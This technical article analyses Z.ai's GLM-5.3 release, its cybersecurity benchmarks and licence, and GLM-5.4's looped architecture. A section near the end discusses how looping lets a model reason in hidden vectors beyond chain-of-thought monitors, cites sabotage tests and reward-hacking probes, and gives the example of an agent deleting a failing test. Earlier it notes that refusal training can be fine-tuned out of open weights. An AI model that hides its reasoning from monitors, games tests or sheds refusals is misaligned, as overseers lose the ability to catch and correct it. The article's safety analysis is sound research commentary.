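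Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August under a licence it had written itself. Anyone could host GLM-5.2 without asking permission, but the new licence sets a condition for very large companies that sell access to models. Some of Mistral's shareholders are very large companies, but Mistral itself is not.

### What the tests measured

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All of its gains came from post-training, the stage in which a finished base model practises tasks and learns from the results. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores:

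| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in real software (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | How far the model gets in turning real flaws into working attacks (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed out of 869, with a limit of 2 or 6 hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line tasks (%) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
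| DeepSWE | Software engineering tasks (%) | 46.2 | 66.9 |

On the model card, Z.ai calls the security skills "emergent" and writes that they "developed faster than we expected". Axios, however, reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks than its predecessor, a rise of 7.3 points that is well beyond chance. Its lead over the American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), could be due to chance. A single run of this size has a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so the three models are level on this test.

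GLM-5.3 had become as good as the leading closed models at finding flaws, but it remained clearly behind at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, Fable 5 reached 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%, both more than 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3. In the six-hour version of ExploitGym, they completed 247 and 293 tasks, at least roughly twice as many as GLM-5.3.

Z.ai ran the security tests on its own model. To prevent cheating, it removed the records of later changes to the software, which could have revealed the answers, and limited the model's internet access to a few sites for installing tools. The Italian site noze, in its article *GLM-5.3*, welcomed the detailed notes on method because they allow others to repeat the tests or dispute them. It also pointed out that Z.ai's notes on ExploitGym list only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as evaluated by Z.ai. The results for American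 models must come from elsewhere, and the test conditions may have differed.

Z.ai adjusted ExploitGym's time limits for each model's usual speed, so they are not clock hours. It gave those speeds as 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that every model could write the same number of tokens. Z.ai's note could also mean that each model got two hours at its usual speed, which would be about 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. In that case, the fair comparison is between GLM-5.3's two-hour result and Kimi K3's six-hour result, since both would allow a little over 800,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 still leads, 105 tasks to 70, but by much less than the 105 to 36 in the two-hour column.

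Artificial Analysis tested the models on professional office work, in one of the few evaluations not run by Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769 points, compared with 1,508 for GLM-5.2 and 1,743 for Fable 5. This supports the claim that post-training made the model much better in general, but it doesn't confirm the security scores.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments before it released the weights. On the day of the announcement, it also opened a website listing flaws that its models had found. Z.ai counted more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The company wrote on X that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed "an open shield". Open-source maintainers could apply to have a GLM model scan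 their code.

Much less is known about the hardening. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai promised "safety evaluations and security hardening", and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners. The model card that came with the weights has no section on what changed and repeats the security scores from 14 August, so it doesn't show whether the hardening made the model less able or less willing to carry out attacks. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick, concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

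The release date is slightly uncertain. noze gives 25 August, three days early. KIberblick gives 28 August, which fits the promised two weeks and is also the day the company Unsloth began offering compressed versions of the model.

### What hardening can do for a public model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. None of this works once someone has downloaded the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training, for example to refuse requests for help with an attack.

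Anyone who has the weights can change the model's refusal training. Z.ai's licence expressly permits fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples), and Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Training a model to stop refusing takes far less work than training it to find software flaws, because the knowledge is already in the model. Refusal training can therefore deter casual misuse, but it is a weak barrier against a group with some expertise and enough hardware.

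The delay may have been more useful for the time it gave defenders. If a partner used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on 16 August, the software's maintainers had 12 days to fix it before anyone could download the model. That is enough time for some urgent repairs, but it is short for flaws in an operating system or a company's server software, where users also have to install the fix.

Withholding the weights also gave only limited protection, because GLM-5.2, which has the same base, was already public. A well-funded group could have trained that model for security work, though it would have needed skill, practice tasks and computing power comparable to Z.ai's to get similar results.

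Most individuals don't have the hardware to run the full model. At the usual precision of 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes. Unsloth's versions, which store the parameters less exactly, range from 801 gigabytes down to 217, with a marked loss of quality at the smallest sizes. According to KIberblick, an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a 467-gigabyte version. The site argues that the release therefore helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone able to afford this could also pay $20 for access to a commercial model. This is only partly convincing, because a commercial provider can refuse the request, as Hugging Face's security team found, or report the customer, and a criminal group can rent the hardware by the hour.

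On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open-weight models with security skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat and cites tests of other open-weight models, including a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI safety institutes in July. But Kimi K3 scored lower than GLM-5.3 on both CyberGym and ExploitGym, so reassuring results for Kimi K3 don't show that GLM-5.3 poses little threat.

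### The licence, clause by clause

The licence is short, and Z.ai publishes it in English and Chinese. Most of it follows the MIT licence almost word for word. Anyone may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the "Software", which covers the weights, the configuration files, and the code for running and training the model. Z.ai added an explicit right to run, deploy and fine-tune the Software and to make derivative works.

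The licence then adds a new condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. It applies if the licensee or one of its affiliates operates a "Model as a Service" business, and the licensee and its affiliates together have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose.

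Model as a Service means giving others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An ordinary API meets this definition. As noze explains, the licence makes exceptions for building the model into a specific feature of a product for end users and for passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts.

A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales can run GLM-5.3 for its own programmers without a review, because it doesn't sell model access. A phone maker of the same size can use it to power a search feature. A small hosting company can sell API access to anyone. Amazon needs a review, because it sells model access and its revenue is many times the threshold. The condition covers "any commercial purpose", so Amazon would need a review even to use the model in its warehouses.

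Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review. The English text requires it to do so "reasonably", so a rejected company could argue in court that it had not. The clause sets no deadline, criteria or fee. Because some users need the licensor's permission, GLM-5.3 is not open source under the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. For nearly everyone else, the licence works like the MIT licence.

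In the same week, Z.ai released *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters, under the ordinary MIT licence, without that condition. Z.ai had first offered the model anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", and by its own count more than 500,000 people tried it. By 2 September users had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full GLM-5.3.

### Kimi K3's lower threshold

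Other Chinese companies had already moved away from the MIT licence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July with a licence that requires a separate agreement from companies that sell model access and take in more than $20 million over 12 months, again including affiliates. Z.ai's threshold is 500 times as high. *免费的代价*, an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, also describes the terms of a third model, MiniMax M3.

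| Model | Who needs the maker's consent | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | Nothing beyond the MIT terms |
| GLM-5.3 | Sellers of model access with over $10 billion in revenue | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with over $20 million in revenue | Sign a separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies earning over $20 million a year from the product concerned | Sign a separate agreement |

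Moonshot AI also wants products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name Kimi K3. Its licence is openly commercial. According to reports cited by 钛媒体, the company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August and asking for up to 30% of the revenue. The $20 million figure only determines who has to negotiate, and the share is set in the negotiations.

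Mistral is large enough that Kimi K3's licence would almost certainly require it to sign a contract with Moonshot AI before hosting the model. Z.ai's licence probably lets Mistral host GLM-5.3 without asking anyone for permission.

### Does the condition apply to Mistral?

Mistral sells API access, so it meets the first half of the test. Its revenue is far below $10 billion, because a fast-growing AI company with sales on that scale would be worth far more than Mistral's €21 billion. For comparison, Z.ai was worth about $44 billion on the Hong Kong exchange in early October, with half-year revenue of 954 million yuan (roughly $135 million).

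The English licence doesn't define "affiliates", and Brand and Lambert warned in September that this would create uncertainty and discourage companies from adopting the model. Commenters have since asked whether ASML, the Dutch company that bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025, counts as an affiliate of Mistral. If it does, its annual sales of more than €30 billion put Mistral over the threshold.

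The definition of an affiliate probably doesn't include a shareholder with 11%. In English-language contracts, an affiliate is usually a parent company, a subsidiary or another company with the same parent, and a shareholder with 11% doesn't control the company on its own. If the definition included every investor, almost any start-up with a large backer would exceed the threshold, which would defeat its purpose.

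The Chinese text is more ambiguous. It uses the term 关联方 ("related parties"), which Chinese law does define, as Brand and Lambert note. Chinese accounting rules, for instance, apply it to a company with significant influence over another, which can include a minority shareholder. They generally treat a shareholder with at least 20% of the votes as having such influence, and ASML's original stake was about half that. A smaller shareholder can also qualify if it takes part in the company's decisions, and ASML's finance chief joined a committee that advises Mistral on strategy. Even under the broader definition, ASML would be a borderline case.

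Samsung Electronics, another large shareholder, has far higher sales than ASML. If ASML and Mistral were affiliates, ASML would also need a review before it could run its own copy of GLM-5.3 for commercial work, because Mistral sells model access.

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai appears to have said publicly how it interprets the clause, or whether Mistral passed a review anyway. Z.ai has little reason to challenge a European host that promotes its models. Still, a customer planning to depend on GLM-5.3 for years could reasonably ask Mistral for written confirmation that its rights don't depend on who its shareholders are.

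Mistral went ahead and had GLM-5.3 on its cloud by 29 September, when it retired GLM-5.2 for new projects. It probably did not start before 28 August, when the weights became public. In December, Mistral referred to customers "already building with GLM-5.3" but gave no starting date.

### Security or money

Z.ai introduced the condition with a model whose security capabilities had worried the company, and it called the check a security review. A sensible argument for the review is that a few large cloud providers reach many customers, so checking how they detect misuse could protect more people than checking hundreds of small hosts. A review might cover how a provider screens new customers or how it responds to attempts to use the model for an attack.

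But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Z.ai requires a review only from the companies with the highest revenue, so Amazon and Microsoft need one despite their large security teams, while a small host with no abuse monitoring does not. Neither does a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines. If Z.ai had mainly wanted to prevent misuse, it could have set conditions for every host, such as keeping logs or blocking certain requests.

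Those companies could also take the most business from Z.ai. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from its own platform and API, according to 钛媒体. When a customer uses GLM-5.2 through a large American cloud provider, the provider can keep all the revenue. To offer GLM-5.3, the provider needs Z.ai's approval, and Z.ai can negotiate a price before granting it.

On 6 October, Amazon Web Services added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service and agreed to share revenue with Z.ai according to usage. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reported that Z.ai had made similar arrangements with several other foreign clouds and with Alibaba Cloud, and had reached an understanding with Huawei Cloud. The report doesn't name the other foreign companies, so Mistral could be among them, but the licence doesn't require a host below the threshold to pay.

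Investors treated this as a source of income. Z.ai's shares were up more than 5% that morning. According to 金融界's *智谱GLM-5.3接入亚马逊云科技Bedrock，智谱与多家云厂商达成收入分成安排* (2026), an AI-generated market report, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion, partly because of new terms with large cloud providers from October. The coverage of the Amazon deal discusses revenue but doesn't mention a security review.

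Z.ai's earnings from the deal are hard to estimate because neither side has published the percentage. *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成* (吕, 2026) compares the deal with Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google, which reportedly brought in $2.16 billion in 2025, of which the two clouds kept about 16%. Z.ai is in a weaker position because Amazon can't offer Claude without Anthropic, but a customer who finds GLM-5.3 too expensive on Bedrock can download the weights or use a smaller host that owes Z.ai nothing. Moonshot AI's reported request for up to 30% is a better guide to what the maker of an open-weight model might hope for.

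The commercial reading explains more of the clause than the security reading, especially the $10 billion threshold. Z.ai may still have been sincerely concerned about misuse, since it delayed the weights at some disadvantage to itself, and a review could serve both purposes. There is no direct evidence that the clause led Amazon to negotiate. Amazon may have wanted Z.ai's technical support or early access to later models.

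The arrangement is good for Mistral as long as the threshold stays where it is, because Mistral can offer the same model that Amazon sells without having to give Z.ai a share. Z.ai can't withdraw the terms it has already granted for GLM-5.2, but it can choose new ones for each release, including GLM-5.4.

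## GLM-5.4, November 2026: running part of the network twice

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 through further training on an unchanged base model. For GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, it changed how the network runs. Each token passes through 28 of the 78 layers twice, with the same weights both times. In a passage that Willison quotes, Z.ai describes this Loop Transformer as "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count".

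According to Maier, Z.ai argues that large software projects, mechanical design and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge. The usual way to add computation is to add layers, but each of GLM-5's mixture-of-experts layers has nearly 10 billion parameters. Adding 28 more would bring the total to just over a trillion and need about 275 gigabytes more memory at one byte per parameter. Running existing layers again needs no extra memory for weights.

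In its Chinese announcement, Z.ai promised that GLM-5.4 would perform like a larger model without adding parameters. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) reported that Z.ai placed it alongside models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The loop alone doesn't explain that figure, since an ordinary network as deep as the looped one would have only about one trillion parameters. Any further gain would have to come from better training.

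### A token's path through the model

The architecture diagram in Z.ai's post shows which layers repeat. For each token, the model carries out these steps:

1. Turn the token into a vector of 6,144 numbers.
2. Run layers 1 to 26 once.
3. Run layers 27 to 54. Each layer selects earlier tokens to attend to and stores its keys and values for the current token in the main cache.
4. Use a gate to write part of the resulting change into the vector.
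5. Run layers 27 to 54 again on the updated vector, with the same weights and the same selected tokens, and use the gate again to write the change.
6. Run layers 55 to 78 once.
7. Turn the final vector into scores for the next token.

The number of layer runs per token is therefore

26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106,

which is 36% more than the 78 runs in an ordinary pass. By the dimensions of GLM-5, the 28 repeated layers use about 14 billion parameters per token. If the rest of the network is the same, each token requires about 54 billion multiplications with the weights instead of 40 billion.

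A token may also use more distinct parameters. Its vector has changed by the second pass, so the router in each looped layer could well pick different experts. The token might then use up to 16 of that layer's 256 experts, plus the shared one.

The percentage of compute that the loop adds depends on how much text is in the context window. The estimates below are for one token at the end of a full window of 1,048,576 tokens. They assume that GLM-5.4 still runs the indexer in one layer out of four, as GLM-5.2 does.

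| Part of the work | Single pass | Added by the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 14 billion |
| Sparse attention | 11 billion | 4 billion |
| Indexer | 84 billion | 0 |
| Total | 135 billion | 18 billion |

The loop adds about 35% to the computation for a short prompt, when most of that computation is multiplication by the weights. For a full-length prompt it adds only 13% to 14%, because the indexer accounts for most of the total and Z.ai doesn't run it again.

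These counts leave out the time spent moving data. The processors have to read the weights of the 28 layers from memory again for the second pass, although a busy server can share each read among many users' tokens. Z.ai reports up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load. It attributes part of this speed to fused kernels, which combine several operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The loop doesn't make the model too slow to use, but working out how much it slows the model would require figures for an unlooped version under the same load.

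### Gates against growing activations

Each layer adds its result to the token's vector, so the numbers in the vector, called activations, tend to get larger on the way through the network. During the original training, layer 55 only received vectors that had been through layers 27 to 54 once. When Z.ai first tried the loop, the second pass overwrote the vector. The activations grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any in training.

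Z.ai solved this with a gate, a small component that sets how much of each pass's change goes into the vector. It sets a separate value for every token and every pass, as Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article by AI agents on a French news site, also explains. Accounts of Z.ai's post describe the gate in words rather than with a formula. A common way to write such a gate would be

h₁ = h₀ + g₁ (F(h₀) − h₀)

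h₂ = h₁ + g₂ (F(h₁) − h₁)

Here h₀ is the vector that leaves layer 26, F stands for the 28 looped layers, and g₁ and g₂ are gate values between 0 and 1 for the two passes. A value of 0 discards the change, and a value of 1 keeps all of it.

Suppose the vector has a length of 100 when it leaves layer 26, and each pass would add 60 in the same direction. Without gates, the length would be 160 after one pass and 220 after two, while layer 55 expects about 160. With g₁ = 0.2 and g₂ = 1, it would be 112 after the first pass and 172 after the second, much closer to what layer 55 can handle. (The numbers are invented, and real vectors also change direction.)

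Z.ai found a similar pattern after training. The first pass applies only a small part of its update and the second applies its full update, but the first pass applies more on harder tokens. In the formula above, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1 would give h₂ = F(h₀), the same output as the original network without a loop. GLM-5.4 therefore seems to stay close to the original network on easy tokens and use the loop more on hard ones. This would suit a model that Z.ai converted from an existing one, since most tokens never needed a second pass.

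It also means some of the computation achieves little. The closing bracket of a function goes through 106 layer runs, the same number as a difficult line of logic. Z.ai wants to vary the number of passes in future so that harder tokens get more.

### A shared cache for both passes

Layers 27 to 54 produce new keys and values on the second pass because their input has changed. The simplest design would store both sets in the key-value cache. Maier writes that this doubles the memory cost, which is true for the looped layers but not for the whole model, whose cache would grow by 36%. At two bytes per number, the extra entries for a full window would take up

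1,048,576 tokens × 28 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 33.8 gigabytes.

GLM-5.4 doesn't store them. On the second pass, each layer reads the entries that the first pass stored for the selected tokens. It keeps its own second-pass entries only for the latest 128 tokens, about 13 lines of code. These take up

128 tokens × 28 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes,

or one 8,192nd as much. The extra memory stays the same however long the text gets.

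This determines how many customers a host such as Mistral can serve from one server. If the cache stores each number in one byte, as Z.ai's did in its large-scale agent training according to SemiAnalysis, the saving is about 17 gigabytes per session. That gives a server with eight H200 cards room for seven full-length sessions instead of five.

The shared cache limits what the second pass can use. For example, a coding agent may need a function defined 3,000 lines before the line it is working on. When the model read that definition, it refined the vectors of those tokens in the second pass. Layers 27 to 54 no longer have the refined entries, because the definition is far outside the 128-token window, so they use the entries from the first pass. The last 24 layers, 55 to 78, can still look up the results of the second pass for any earlier token, because they run after the loop and their cache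 covers the whole context.

### Reusing the selection of earlier tokens

The second pass reuses the 2,048 earlier tokens that the indexer picked in the first pass. Picking a new set would add about 30 billion multiplications per token at the end of a full window, more than the rest of the second pass requires. Z.ai says that reusing the selection performs almost as well as selecting again.

That is plausible, since IndexShare already works with one selection for several neighbouring layers. GLM-5.4's loop runs the same layer again on a vector that the gate has usually changed only a little, so the layer would probably select mostly the same tokens.

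The second pass will probably rarely need tokens that the first pass didn't select, but those cases could be important. Suppose the first pass establishes that a function fails because of a setting in another file, and no layer has selected the tokens of that setting. The second pass can't retrieve them, because it can use only the tokens the first pass selected and the latest 128. The model can still select them in the last 24 layers, which are outside the loop, or when it writes the next token. In thinking mode, it can also write down that it needs to check the setting, which will influence what the indexer selects from then on. An average score over many tasks could hide occasional failures of this kind, and "almost as well" is Z.ai's own assessment.

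### Why Z.ai converted a trained model

Z.ai could have trained a looped model from scratch, but such models have tended to fall behind ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. One reason is that if every token needs 36% more computation, the model trains on fewer tokens. The computation that trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens would have trained a looped version on about 21 trillion. An ordinary network can also use the same extra computation for more layers with their own weights, which can store more information than one set of layers used twice.

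Conversion avoids most of this computation. Z.ai took the finished GLM-5 base model, which had already learned language and code, and trained it further with the loop in place. The looped layers started from the trained weights, so the further training mainly had to adjust them to a second pass and set the gates. Maier reports that Z.ai tried the loop on models with 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters. At 30 billion parameters, the looped version needed only about 10% more training computation in total.

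Maier, Le Fil IA and *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (Faisal, 2026) all describe the conversion as part of continued training of the base model, though some reports placed it in the later reinforcement-learning stage. Continued training also makes more technical sense, because the model predicts every token of a text and gets a correction for each prediction. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward, which is little information for teaching 28 layers to work in a new way. Z.ai presumably carried out reinforcement learning afterwards, as it did for earlier versions.

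Z.ai built GLM-5.4 from the base model behind GLM-5.3 rather than from GLM-5.3 itself, so it had to repeat the post-training or find some way to transfer its results. A difference between the two models' scores could therefore come from the loop, new training data or changes to the post-training.

### From the Universal Transformer to Inkling 2 Mini

Researchers have reused layers since at least 2018, when the Universal Transformer applied the same weights repeatedly instead of giving each layer its own. It could also make fewer passes at some positions in the text than at others, much like the variable number of passes Z.ai now plans.

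For several years, interest in the idea was mostly theoretical. *Primers • Looped Transformers*, an online introduction, traces the later work. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed that a fixed set of transformer layers run in a loop can imitate a general-purpose computer, including branches and function calls. A year later, Yang and colleagues found that sharing weights helps a transformer carry out methods that improve an answer step by step, and do so with far fewer parameters.

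In 2025, researchers applied the approach to general language models. Geiping and colleagues trained a "recurrent-depth" model that gave better answers when it ran more loops after training, so a user could improve accuracy by using more computation, without the model writing a longer answer. Zhu and colleagues followed with Ouro, a family of looped models that learn when to stop, so that a simple input needs fewer passes than a difficult one.

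Three days before GLM-5.4, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model small enough for a laptop. It has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Like GLM-5.4, it loops the middle of the network. The layers at either end mainly translate between tokens and the model's internal representation, so repeating them would probably help less.

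| | GLM-5.4 | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 750 billion | 26.4 billion |
| Stored layers | 78 | 24 |
| Looped layers and passes | 28, twice | 12, three times |
| Layer runs per token | 106 | 48 |
| Active parameters, counted once | about 40 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Active parameters, counted at every use | about 54 billion (estimate) | 5.4 billion |

The last two rows show that the term "active parameters" is ambiguous for looped models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives both figures and calls the larger one "weight activations". Artificial Analysis uses "active parameters" for the larger figure and puts the smaller one at 3.1 billion for text. Buyers comparing looped models with others need to check which figure the maker reports, since the larger one is the better guide to computation.

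Thinking Machines Lab also released a research model that can run with different numbers of loops, so the effect of looping can be measured without changing the weights. More passes improved its results on tests of long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge, such as SimpleQA Verified, which asks short questions with a single correct answer. The company explains that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the loop as a trick that makes the model work as if it had more parameters, but by these results that is true only of reasoning.

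If the same holds for GLM-5.4, the loop may help it follow the logic of a large program, but it won't help it remember a rarely used software library. A model with 2 trillion distinct parameters would have an advantage there. A coding agent can partly compensate by searching the documentation, which is how Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling 2 Mini makes up for its limited knowledge.

In tests by Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the Intelligence Index. It cost $0.59 per task instead of $3.53 and took 9 minutes instead of 38. Thinking Machines Lab says looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, but Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, compared with Qwen's 110,000. The claim may still be right, because looping shortened the research model's answers when only the number of passes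 changed, and how much a model writes also depends on its training. Looping may not be the cheapest approach, since OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28 points to Inkling's 20 and cost only $0.15 per task.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A person or another program can monitor the reasoning that a model writes in thinking mode. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix a fault and will delete the failing test instead, the monitor can stop it. This method depends on the model reasoning in writing. A looped model can do more of its reasoning between one token and the next, in vectors that people can't read directly. Z.ai's looped 30-billion-parameter model wrote slightly shorter answers, which Z.ai took as a sign that some of the reasoning had moved into the loop.

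*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure how much such hidden reasoning an architecture allows. Roughly, opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computing steps, each dependent on the one before, that a model can carry out without writing anything readable in between. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model can work it out, even before training begins. Redwood recommends it as a complement to tests of what a model can do without written reasoning and of how well monitors work.

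By a simple count of layers, the longest chain is 78 steps in GLM-5 and 106 in GLM-5.4. The cache design keeps it at 106 because the second pass reads entries from the first, but the first never reads entries from the second. If it did, the model could pass a hidden result from the end of the loop for one token to the start of the loop for the next, and the chain would grow with the length of the text. Z.ai chose this design to save memory, but it also limits how far the model can reason without writing.

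An increase from 78 to 106 is modest. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, argues that depth matters far more than how a developer achieves it. By that argument, a network with 32 layers that runs twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers that runs once. The author guesses that the looped network might be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute. GLM-5.4 would then be about as hard to monitor as an ordinary model with 106 layers.

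The main concern in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is that OpenAI could train a model to use many loops, release it with few, and increase the number when competitors catch up. Z.ai's plan to give harder tokens more passes would also increase the hidden depth, and it would do so on the tokens where a monitor most needs to see the reasoning. Increasing the number of passes in GLM-5.4 itself would be harder, because Z.ai trained it for two and a third would probably need more training to be useful.

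Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of more passes on its research model. Without writing any reasoning, the model could solve tasks that would take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. Looping therefore increased what the model could do without visible reasoning, but 37 seconds of human work is still very little compared with the hours-long programming jobs that Z.ai advertises.

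The effects on monitoring were milder. With more loops, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and the model did not tend to do more sabotage in tests that gave it the opportunity. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a company that was releasing a looped model at the time. The network tested was also much smaller than GLM-5.4, and a larger model might be able to do more in each pass. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also cites a September post which found that, in one setting, monitors could follow the written reasoning of deep recurrent models less reliably than that of normal ones.

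If the written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers could try reading the vectors after each pass instead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested this on a tiny looped model with 2.3 million parameters. She trained it on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information that the model could use to get the reward. She then trained probes, simple programs that look for a pattern in the vectors, to detect these cases at every loop. The probes perfectly separated the cases with a leak from those without one.

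But her control probes also got perfect scores. One read a version of the model from before the reinforcement learning, when it couldn't yet have learned to exploit the leak, and another read only the input. The probes were evidently detecting the leak in the input, so their scores couldn't show whether the model was reasoning about how to use it. The model was also far too small for the experiment to settle whether such probes could work on GLM-5.4. The experiment is still a useful warning, because without the controls the perfect score would have looked like a success.

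Other researchers want to build models that do the opposite of looping. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a network that can stop at an intermediate layer once it has done enough to predict the next token. Training then rewards it for stopping early. This leaves the model less room to reason inside the network, so it has to write out more of its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. But every written token takes time and costs money, and saving tokens is one of the reasons for looping.

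For people who use GLM-5.4 today, the practical difference is probably small. Its written reasoning is still long, sometimes too long, and the model can't plan a large programming job in 106 layer runs without writing anything down. But a monitor that worked well on GLM-5.3 may work less well on GLM-5.4, so companies that rely on one should test it again after switching.

### How an image becomes tokens

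GLM-5.4 is also the first of the GLM-5 flagships to accept images. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash already accepted images, videos and files, although Faisal calls GLM-5.4 the first in the whole GLM line to accept images. Accounts of the release include little detail about how Z.ai built the image input, but it probably uses roughly the same method as most language models that accept images.

The software first cuts the image into small squares, often 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a square consists of

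14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

A separate, smaller network, the image encoder, turns each square into a vector. It uses attention to relate the squares to each other, so the vector for part of a button can reflect that the button belongs to a login form. Many encoders then merge every four neighbouring squares into one to save space. A final step converts the resulting vectors to the length the language model uses.

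The language model then processes the image vectors together with the text vectors. If a user sends a screenshot and asks why the button is in the wrong place, the question's tokens can attend to the part of the screenshot that shows the button. In GLM-5.4, the image tokens would also go through the loop, with their own gate values.

The model looks up a text token's vector in a table, using the token's number in its vocabulary. Image tokens have no such number, because the encoder computes their vectors from the pixels. This is why a model can accept images without being able to produce them. It can still draw indirectly by writing code, as GLM-5.4 did when Willison asked it for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle.

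With the sizes above, a screenshot of 1,120 by 840 pixels has 80 × 60 = 4,800 squares, which become 1,200 tokens after merging. A window of a million tokens would hold more than 800 of these screenshots. A coding agent building a website might take a screenshot after every change to compare the page with the design. After 200 changes, the screenshots alone would take up 240,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the window.

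Large images use more tokens. A screenshot from a 4K monitor, which has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, would use more than 10,000, so many services shrink such images before they reach the model. Shrinking can make small text illegible, so a user who wants the model to read an error message in the corner of a large screen may get a better answer by cropping the image or pasting the message as text.

GLM-5's original training data consisted of text and code, so Z.ai must have taught the model to use images later, perhaps during the same continued training that introduced the loop. Developers usually do this by training on pictures paired with text, such as photographs with captions, scanned pages with their contents, or screenshots with the code that produced them. The encoder learns to produce vectors that the language model can use, and the language model learns what they represent. Pairs of screenshots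 and code are especially valuable for a coding model, because they teach it both to write the code for a page it sees and to find the line that causes a visible fault.

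## What has been measured about GLM-5.4

Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models", which are about three to four times its size. Maier notes that the 23 November announcement gave no benchmark scores for the model itself. The published evidence consists of an experiment on a much smaller model, a comparison with GLM-5.3 and a few trials by outsiders.

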